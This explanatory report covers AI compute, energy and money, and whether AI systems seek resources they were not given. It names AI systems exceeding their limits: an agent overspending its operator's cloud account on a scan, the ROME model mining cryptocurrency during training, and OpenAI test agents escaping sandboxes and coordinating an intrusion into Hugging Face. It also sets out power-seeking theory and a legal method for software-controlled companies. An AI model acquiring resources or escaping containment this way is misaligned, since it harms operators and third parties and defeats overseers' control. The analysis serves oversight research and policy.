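# Compute, energy and capital: what AI systems can command, and how compute infrastructure could be overseen

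## Compute, energy and capital, and how one is turned into another

Building or running a large artificial intelligence (AI) model requires specialised chips, electricity to power and cool them, and money to pay for both. "Compute" usually means both the capacity to carry out calculations and the chips and data centres that provide it. Energy here mostly means electricity, and capital means money that someone can spend, lend or invest.

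Researchers and governments study compute, energy and capital together for two reasons. First, AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions through software tools with little or no human involvement between steps) might come to control these resources themselves, either through someone's account, wallet or contract, or by taking them without permission. Second, large models need so much hardware that its suppliers can notice, and sometimes stop, what a developer or an AI system is doing. Both issues depend on how much of one resource is needed to obtain another, and how long the exchange takes.

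### From the chip to the data centre

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations AI needs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that most of these calculations can run in parallel, which accelerators handle far more effectively than ordinary processors. The most common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the most common GPU of 2023 and 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which has since become a unit for comparing chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expresses every chip in its *AI Chip Sales* database in "H100-equivalents", calculated by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips is about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

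A server is a computer that holds several accelerators, typically eight for the H100, along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. A cluster is a group of servers linked by a network fast enough for them to share one job. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the clusters and their power supply and cooling. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. One site can run work for many customers at once.

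### The firms between a chip and its user

The World Bank's *Compute* describes a supply chain in which Nvidia or AMD designs the chip, a manufacturer such as TSMC makes it, and a firm such as Dell or HPE builds it into a server. Ownership of the servers is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The owner may keep its machines in its own building or put them with a colocation operator such as Equinix or Digital Realty, which rents out space and power and leaves the customer to run the machines. A compute provider rents out accelerators that it runs itself. The largest providers, known as "hyperscalers", are the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave are known as "neoclouds".

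Even leading AI developers are customers in this chain. OpenAI rents most of the compute it uses, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025.

Compute is sometimes resold before it reaches the people who use it. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis analysts who also broker rentals, describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler signs a long contract with a neocloud and resells the compute to an AI laboratory, taking a cut. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit. The analysts had also heard of customers who divide up a rented cluster and sublet the parts. In either case, the firm that runs the machines may have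 no contract with the people who use them.

### Training, inference and the units

In training, a program works through a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A large training run is a single job that uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, while inference consists of many small jobs that a provider can spread over separate machines. The same accelerators can usually do either. According to the World Bank, the compute used to train AI models doubled about every 24 months before deep learning took hold around 2010 and about every six months afterwards, and inference could eventually need more compute than training.

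People in the field count calculations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Some writers use "FLOPS" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

US export controls use a different measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score whichever format the manufacturer advertises. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has used a TPP of 21,000 as one of the limits below which it will consider exports to China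 case by case. Nvidia's H200 falls below that limit.

Providers rent compute by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator in use for one hour. Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, measured in megawatts (MW). A site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. A data centre also needs power for things other than computing, chiefly cooling. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computers, or "IT power". Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a PUE at peak load of about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else when it has no better evidence about a site.

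### One cluster in every unit

A cluster of 12,000,000 TPP shows how the units fit together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, above this amount of computing power, a US rule of November 2026 restricts what data centres may offer to companies based in China and certain other countries.

It takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). The H100's specification lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832 per chip. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96. At eight chips per server, 758 H100s need 95 servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's round figure of about 750 chips.

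**Speed.** Much training work uses 16-bit numbers, on which the H100's peak is about half as high, some 990 trillion operations a second. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Assume 40%, a conventional figure for a well-run job:

758 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

**Time.** Several laws on large models start to apply at a training total of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster would need 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days, to reach the lower total, and more than ten years to reach the higher. These times assume the 40% figure. At 30% the lower total would take 514 days, and at 50% it would take 309. The number format also affects the time. Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and a run that used them throughout, at the same 40%, would reach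 the lower total in about 193 days.

**Power.** Assuming a rated draw of 700 watts for each H100 in a server, 758 chips draw 0.53 MW. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, by the rule of thumb in the same Epoch database, because servers, network and cooling add to the load. That makes 1.06 MW. If the doubling fits an efficient site with a PUE of 1.2, the total for the same computers at a site with a PUE of 1.4 would be 1.24 MW. A fair working figure is about 1.2 MW, or some 29 megawatt-hours over a full day.

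**Money.** Running the cluster for a day uses 758 × 24 = 18,192 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A day's rent is about $50,000 at the first price and $64,000 at the second. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found that in October Amazon charged $5.97 per H100-hour for prepaid blocks, which would bring the day's rent to nearly $109,000.

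Renting 758 H100s at $2.74 per chip-hour for the 386 days needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, so buying 758 of them would cost $19 million to $30 million before power, space and staff. GMI Cloud rents out chips and so has a reason to make buying look expensive, but even at its lower price a buyer would need more than a year of steady use to spend less than a renter.

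### Current totals

A cluster of 758 chips is large for a university or a start-up but very small by industry standards. The spending figure in the table comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of what the four largest spenders report to their investors.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute running worldwide, end of 2025 | about 16 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
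| Power capacity of 99 large AI data centres, November 2026 | 20.4 GW, of which 15.7 GW for the computers | Epoch AI |
| Largest sites by IT power, November 2026 | Colossus 2 (Memphis), 1,246 MW; New Carlisle, 1,037 MW; Stargate Abilene, 824 MW | Epoch AI |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |

The power figures describe capacity, and average use is typically 60% to 80% of that. At their present size, the 99 large AI sites in Epoch's database would therefore consume about 107 to 143 terawatt-hours a year (20.4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.6 or 0.8). This estimate excludes smaller AI sites, which are harder to find, and all the data centres that do other work.

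The figures for single sites are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its IT-power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In early November its ranking still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, which holds about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two thousand times as many as the cluster calculated above. If all of it could work on one training run at the same efficiency, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

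Current earnings alone no longer cover this spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion.

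### Quick and slow conversions

The fastest way to turn money into compute is to rent a few chips. Massed Compute's sales page, *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, offers single GPUs by the hour, with no contract and a set-up time of about 90 seconds. Whole servers dedicated to one customer take one to three days.

The difficulty is renting enough GPUs at once. Most rental business runs on contracts of six months or longer, and providers often have only leftover capacity to offer by the hour. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s, about a twelfth of a 758-GPU cluster, half of the providers they asked had none, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. No equally direct survey of availability exists for the autumn, but prices suggest that supply stayed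 tight. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, citing figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Someone could get around part of this by renting from many providers at once. EconoTimes drew its advertised prices from 34 providers, and 758 chips spread evenly across that many would be about 22 each. This would work well for inference, because separate copies of a model can run in different places as long as each group of chips is big enough to hold one. It would work poorly for training a large model, which depends on fast links between all the chips.

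Owning compute takes longer than renting it. GMI Cloud gives a lead time of 6 to 12 months for buying H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is quick for construction on that scale.

New power supply takes even longer. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years, including permits, grid studies and construction, and a transmission line at about a decade. Gas turbines are back-ordered into the early 2030s. The utility AEP Ohio had to pause connecting data centres to its grid, which threatened Meta's Prometheus site. Meta responded by planning its own gas plant next door, first at 400 MW and then at 700 MW. The think tank IFP also considers new power capacity the main technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the United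 States within five years, and recommends the same solution, on-site generation.

Very rich firms run into these delays too. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald notes, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. OpenAI, which has some of the largest backers in the world, is perhaps the best example of fast growth by renting. The power capacity of its compute roughly tripled during 2024, from about 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, and tripled again during 2025, reaching 1.9 GW by December. Epoch AI converts this to a seventeenfold rise in H100-equivalents over the two years. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more per watt.

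Compute can also be turned into money. A holder of compute can sublet it or sell the output of models that run on it, and a provider with a signed long-term contract can borrow against that contract to buy more chips. Unlike money, compute cannot be stored, because the hours a chip sits idle cannot be used later. Someone gathering resources with no immediate use for them would therefore do better to hold money, or contracts for later delivery, than rented chips.

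How quickly a customer can get chips depends on how many they need. They can rent a few dozen in minutes with a payment card. Renting several hundred in one place takes negotiation and luck, even for a customer who can easily afford the $50,000 a day. Beyond that, a large, sudden gain for one user has to come from chips that others already hold, because the total stock of powered and connected chips hardly changes from month to month. Colossus 1 in Memphis is an example of such a transfer by contract. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user.

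## Using, allocating, influencing, acquiring and owning a resource

Anthropic has rented the chips in Colossus 1, and its models run on them. People often call every such relation "control", but that word leaves out what matters most for oversight, which is who could take the resource back and how fast. It is more precise to distinguish between using, allocating, influencing, acquiring and owning a resource.

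An AI system *uses* the chips and electricity it runs on, but use alone gives it no control over them. A chatbot on a rented server cannot decide how long the rental lasts or what else runs on the server.

An AI system *allocates* a resource when it decides how to divide something that belongs to someone else, within the authority the owner has given it. Scheduling software allocates compute when it assigns jobs to the machines in a data centre. An agent with a company card and a travel budget allocates money. A payment mandate is one way to put the agent's authority in writing.

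An AI system *influences* a resource when its output changes what people do with the resource. People still make the decision, and the system doesn't have to be aiming for this effect.

An AI system *acquires* a resource when it gains control of something nobody assigned to it, by buying or taking it. An agent acquires compute if it opens an account with a second cloud provider on its own initiative, or if it breaks into a server.

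An AI system *owns* a resource only if the law gives it title. Control and title can each exist without the other. A car thief controls a car he does not own, and a small child can own a house that only a guardian can sell.

A system can have several of these relationships to resources at once. For example, an agent that spends its operator's money also uses the server it runs on. The times in the table are rough.

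| Relation | Who can withdraw the resource | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The operator, the compute provider or the power supplier | Seconds to minutes |
| Allocates | The person who gave the authority, by cancelling the key, card or mandate | Minutes once they notice, though money already spent may be gone |
| Influences | The people who act on the output, by acting differently | At the next decision for a small purchase, years for a building |
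| Acquires | Whoever still has a technical hold on it, such as a bank, a provider or the victim of a theft | Minutes to months after someone notices, and perhaps never for a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Owns | A court or another public authority, sometimes at a creditor's request | Usually months or years |

### Four hard cases

**The $6,531 cloud bill.** On 9 May 2026 an AI agent asked the volunteers behind DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, to register it as a participant. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network and had given it a key, expiring the following week, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Later that day it proposed to scan a whole block of addresses every hour at 100 gigabits per second,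 according to the blog post *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, duplicating the installation. DN42 participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

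The operator announced the shutdown in a message quoted by Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, and gave the reason as "the cost too high and much charges on card". An email sent to DN42's mailing list roughly an hour later put the bill at $6,531.30 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. Kelly cautions that all of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders cannot check against records.

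If the account is accurate, the agent allocated its operator's money, and did it badly. The operator had given it full access to the AWS account and a task that called for renting something. The agent's authority depended on what the operator had agreed to, not just on what the access key let it do. The operator probably didn't intend to spend $6,531 on an index of a hobby network, but the published accounts mention no spending limit. If the operator had set a limit of $50 and the agent had found a way around it, the same servers would count as acquired. The operator could have cancelled the key at any moment, but noticed the problem only about a day later, when the charge reached the card.

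InfoQ describes another case that would look much the same on an invoice. Attackers extracted access keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and ran Anthropic's Claude models on its AWS account. This added $14,000 in charges in a day, when the agency's normal bill was $10 to $15 a month. The attackers had no authority to use the account, so this counts as acquiring compute. The same would be true of an agent that did this with keys it had found.

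Suppose a finance director approves every payment that an AI system recommends. Formally, the system only influences spending, because the director decides. The approval rate doesn't show whether the director is really deciding, since excellent advice and an inattentive director would both produce 100%. A better test is to slip in a few plainly bad recommendations. If the director rejects them, the system is influencing how the money is spent, but if the director approves them too, the system is allocating it, under authority that the director gave by habit. The law professor Shawn Bayern makes the related point in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that software can do a good deal in law merely because a passive person does not object.

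If a model attracts so many customers that its developer builds new data centres, the model has influenced how a large amount of capital is used, but it has not acquired any. Similarly, coffee doesn't acquire land when demand for it leads farmers to plant more. It would still be influence if the model had shaped its answers to get the data centres built, though a developer who discovered this would have good reason to worry. The developer can cancel a project that it has only planned. Once it has borrowed the money and signed the contracts, stopping is expensive, and the people who could stop the project may have strong reasons to continue.

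A cryptocurrency wallet depends on a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. Suppose a person puts $1,000 into a wallet and lets an agent create the key and keep it secret, so only the agent can spend the money. At first the agent is allocating the money, because the person entrusted it to the agent. If the person asks for the money back and the agent keeps spending it, the agent no longer has authority and has acquired the money, although no payment record shows the change.

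In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) contrasts software that holds its own bitcoins with automated trading. Trading programs move large sums, but through accounts in the names of people or companies, so nobody thinks of the programs as owners. Software with its own bitcoins could, for example, take payment for storing files and pay for the servers it needs, though it might not earn enough to keep running. Bayern suggests that a court might enforce a judgment against such software by breaking into the system it runs on and seizing its keys. The keys have to be stored on someone's hardware, and whoever runs that hardware can often copy them. If the only copy were deleted, nobody could spend the bitcoins.

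### Why an AI system cannot own anything

In private law, a legal person is anything that can have rights and duties, and so can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Bayern's 2016 article quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, which treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody foresaw. On that view, the DN42 agent's purchases were legally its operator's. The money in the wallet probably still belongs to the person who put it there, because software cannot legally receive a gift.

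An entity does not have to be conscious to own property. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives the example of companies, which own property and pay fines. Fines work on companies because the people inside them fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. An AI system has no such people, so the case for giving it property depends partly on whether the threat of losing that property would change its behaviour.

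### The company without members

Bayern argues that software can get most of the benefits of legal personality without any change in the law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

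1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any rights over the software, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can then own property and make contracts without any human having a say in its internal decisions. The software does not have to be intelligent; an automated escrow service would be enough. Regulators and courts keep their usual powers over the company. An LLC also does not shield people, including the founder, from liability for their own negligence.

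The fourth step is the contested one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and Bayern noticed in his 2014 essay that this rule is not among them. A founder could use the agreement to override the 90-day limit, although Bayern concedes that the omission may have been an oversight.

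Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, holds that a company with no members stops being an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets a company survive for a time with no members. Virginia's statute provides for a company that has no members when it begins. The statutory text seems to me to favour Bayern on definitions, but a provision that allows a temporary gap is weaker support for a permanent one, and a court could easily read the New York section as allowing only a temporary gap.

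His alternatives avoid this problem. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies. In another, the founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, requires 990 to agree to any change, and pays 20 to vote against every change. At most 980 can vote in favour, so the software's instructions stand. Four sympathetic people who agree to act only unanimously would achieve nearly the same thing. According to Bayern, even Scherer appears to accept that such arrangements could work in practice.

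Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks the method works and is therefore dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argues that governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have non-human controllers. One strict state would achieve little alone, because companies can move and states compete for their registrations. Bayern's method also needs only one willing state, because courts elsewhere normally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed.

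### State bans on AI personhood

State legislators have concentrated on AI's own legal status. According to AI Frontiers, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four states have enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, most recently, Tennessee. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

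These laws change little for now, because AI systems already lacked legal personality. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising it later. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws do not address whether something that is not a person can run a company, so Bayern's route remains open.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June 2026, would go further by voiding the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any company. It would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would attribute any assets associated with a system to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The wallet would then have a legal owner, but several parties might qualify, because one firm may develop a model, another deploy it and a third person operate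 the agent. A court would also have to decide whether an operating agreement that defers to software gives it a "similar role". Founders could avoid that question by forming the company in another state.

Supporters of the bans worry that companies would escape responsibility for harm by blaming a legally separate AI system, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. An AI Frontiers article warns, by contrast, that there may be nobody to hold liable if an autonomous agent causes harm and no human was at fault, whereas a court could fine an agent that had property or bar it from compute. The article also concedes that an agent could use property rights to accumulate wealth and power, and that nobody yet knows whether legal penalties would change an AI system's behaviour. For now, deterrence is therefore a weak reason to let AI systems own property.

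### Which safeguard fits which relation

A spending cap is the natural remedy for misallocation, provided it takes effect before the money is spent. AWS's budget tools rely on billing data that can be 24 hours old, so they may act only after an agent has spent the money. AWS also lets customers block the launch of expensive servers, and its activity log records each launch within minutes. InfoQ argues that with controls of this kind, the requests that led to the DN42 bill would have been refused.

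The matching safeguard for acquisition by purchase is a know-your-customer check, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. A company without members would have no owner to name, though Bayern points out that its organisers could lie. The check would not have prevented the DN42 bill, because the agent was spending through its operator's account. It is also weak against theft, because an intruder with a stolen key looks to the provider like the customer it has already checked. Limits on what each key can do help more against theft.

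Neither safeguard limits an AI system's influence over resources. When a company builds data centres because its model sells well, it is spending its own money, and its suppliers know who it is. To slow that growth, a government would have to restrict the construction itself, whatever had prompted it.

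## Whether AI systems seek resources their task does not call for

The agent behind the DN42 bill overspent on a job that did call for renting servers. It would be more worrying if AI systems went after compute, money or access that their job does not call for at all. Computer scientists and philosophers argued that they would do so long before any AI system could rent a server. The argument has three steps:

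1. Resources help with almost any goal.
2. A system that plans well enough will recognise this.
3. It will therefore tend to gather resources, unless something about its goals or its situation makes gathering them a worse choice.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument that AI systems will seek such resources in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to play well. More computing power would improve its play, so Omohundro expected it to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, break into other machines and resist being switched off. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. He assumed a system that always picks the action with the highest expected value on some fixed measure, and much of the later criticism concerns that assumption.

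The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. He argued that agents with very different final goals could share many instrumental ones, a view that became known as the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of shared goals included self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. With advanced enough technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, so an agent whose goal has no upper limit would always have a use for more. Bostrom applied the thesis to a wide range of goals and situations, so there may be exceptions.

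Most of the disagreement is about the third step. More money would help almost everyone pursue their goals, but most people do not rob banks, because they would probably get caught and they think it is wrong. An AI system might likewise recognise that extra servers would help and still have good reason not to take them.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

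In a simple example, an agent can either enter room A and stay there for good, or walk down a corridor and settle for good in room B, C or D. Each room has a different reward, and the four rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The highest reward is in A in 6 of these cases and in B, C or D in the other 18. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the corridor is therefore the best choice in three-quarters of the cases, whatever the four rewards are.

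Turner and colleagues proved results of this form for a large class of environments. Suppose one action keeps open every option that another does, up to a relabelling of the states, and possibly more. Then for any reward function, the first action is optimal in at least half of the versions made by shuffling the rewards among the states. They call this seeking power, where a state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. If room A stands for shutdown, the optimal agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions.

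The proofs assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and always acts optimally, and that reward depends only on the states it visits. Results about final destinations, like the example, also hold only if the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. "Most" counts every shuffling equally, so the theorems do not show what an agent will do with a reward function that a developer chose.

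The relabelling condition matters particularly for resources. A gift of $1,000 probably meets it, because the recipient can leave the money unspent and still do everything they could do before. Stolen money may not, because the thief can no longer carry on as a trusted employee. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a server gains a machine but risks losing the access it already had.

### Objections and replies

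The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. Random desires are as likely to count against holding resources as in favour of it, and Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring them. He did find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, or that give it more choices later. He concluded that these biases offer at best weak support for Bostrom's further claim that superintelligent machines would by default bring catastrophe.

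A defender of the thesis can reply that the last of Gallow's biases still favors seeking resources, because resources are the most obvious way to get more choices later. The reply works for the four rooms and for gifts of money, but less well where taking one thing rules out others. The size of the bias also depends on how one counts outcomes. If room A had three corners, and the agent could value each corner differently, it would be equally likely to choose A or the corridor.

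However, nobody builds optimal planners with random goals. Developers choose what to reward, and language models learn from human writing, in which taking other people's property is usually wrong. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli answered part of this objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that systems need not be optimal to tend to seek power, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards many different outcomes. But this result is still about most parameter settings, and training does not pick settings at random.

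I think a better reply is that training could teach resource-taking directly. In reinforcement learning, a program lets a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If attempts in which the model finds extra tools or access score higher, it will learn to look for them, whether or not it reasons about instrumental goals. The question then is what training rewards, which developers can check.

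Most tasks are also small. An agent that books a flight needs money for the fare but does not need a second data centre. Spare resources might raise its chance of success slightly, but even modest effort or risk in acquiring them would outweigh the gain. The exception is an agent that cannot complete its task, because it has no natural point at which to stop looking for help.

### Cryptocurrency mining during the training of ROME

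*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at Alibaba, reports a case of unrequested resource use by ROME, an AI model trained to do programming tasks with software tools. During reinforcement learning, the model worked in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments meant to contain its actions.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs, and the team matched the firewall's timestamps to episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. The team found in the model's logs that it had started these actions itself.

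The team found that the model had used some of the graphics processors provided for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a remote connection to an outside address. Neither action was part of the task instructions or necessary for the tasks. The team does not report how much capacity the model diverted, for how long, or who would have received the coins.

It explains the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that the mining served some goal, but the team names none. If the mining was instead a side effect, the model may have tried many commands, including a familiar one. Many scripts for mining on other people's servers are online, and a model trained on such text could reproduce one without any plan for the proceeds. The matching timestamps are good evidence that the model misused the processors, but they reveal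 little about why.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

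Two outside accounts supplement OpenAI's technical report. One is *Security incident disclosure* (2026) by Hugging Face, the victim, which hosts AI models and datasets. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). For this investigation, two researchers from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

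They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a makeshift message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The table lists the main machines and accounts the agents used without permission.

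| What the agents used | Whose it was | When | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal store of software packages | OpenAI | 8–20 July, after similar misuse from May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet |
| A sandbox rented from the cloud provider Modal | A customer of Modal | 9–13 July | Ran programs with open internet access |
| An account at an unnamed storage service | A user of that service | 9–13 July | Stored files and credentials |
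| 41 data-processing workers and administrator access to further systems | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Read internal data and collected more credentials |
| A cluster in OpenAI's cloud account | OpenAI | 19–20 July | Gained administrator access and changed network settings |

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out about two days later, on 13 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator access on several clusters. They copied four private code repositories and parts of private datasets. The wider campaign began early on 9 July and involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

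No published account describes the agents earning money or buying compute. The agents used other people's machines as relays, storage and sources of information, while the models kept running at OpenAI's expense. The closest they came to a purchase was on 19 July, when agents created load balancers, which distribute incoming network traffic, in OpenAI's cloud account. Cloud providers normally charge for these, so OpenAI presumably paid.

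OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package store, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store. The next day, responders followed up an alert and found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as missed warnings that the models were breaking out of their test environments.

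Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July prompted another investigation, which connected the two events on 20 July. OpenAI learned what its agents had done 12 days after they reached the internet and a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

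### What the agents were after

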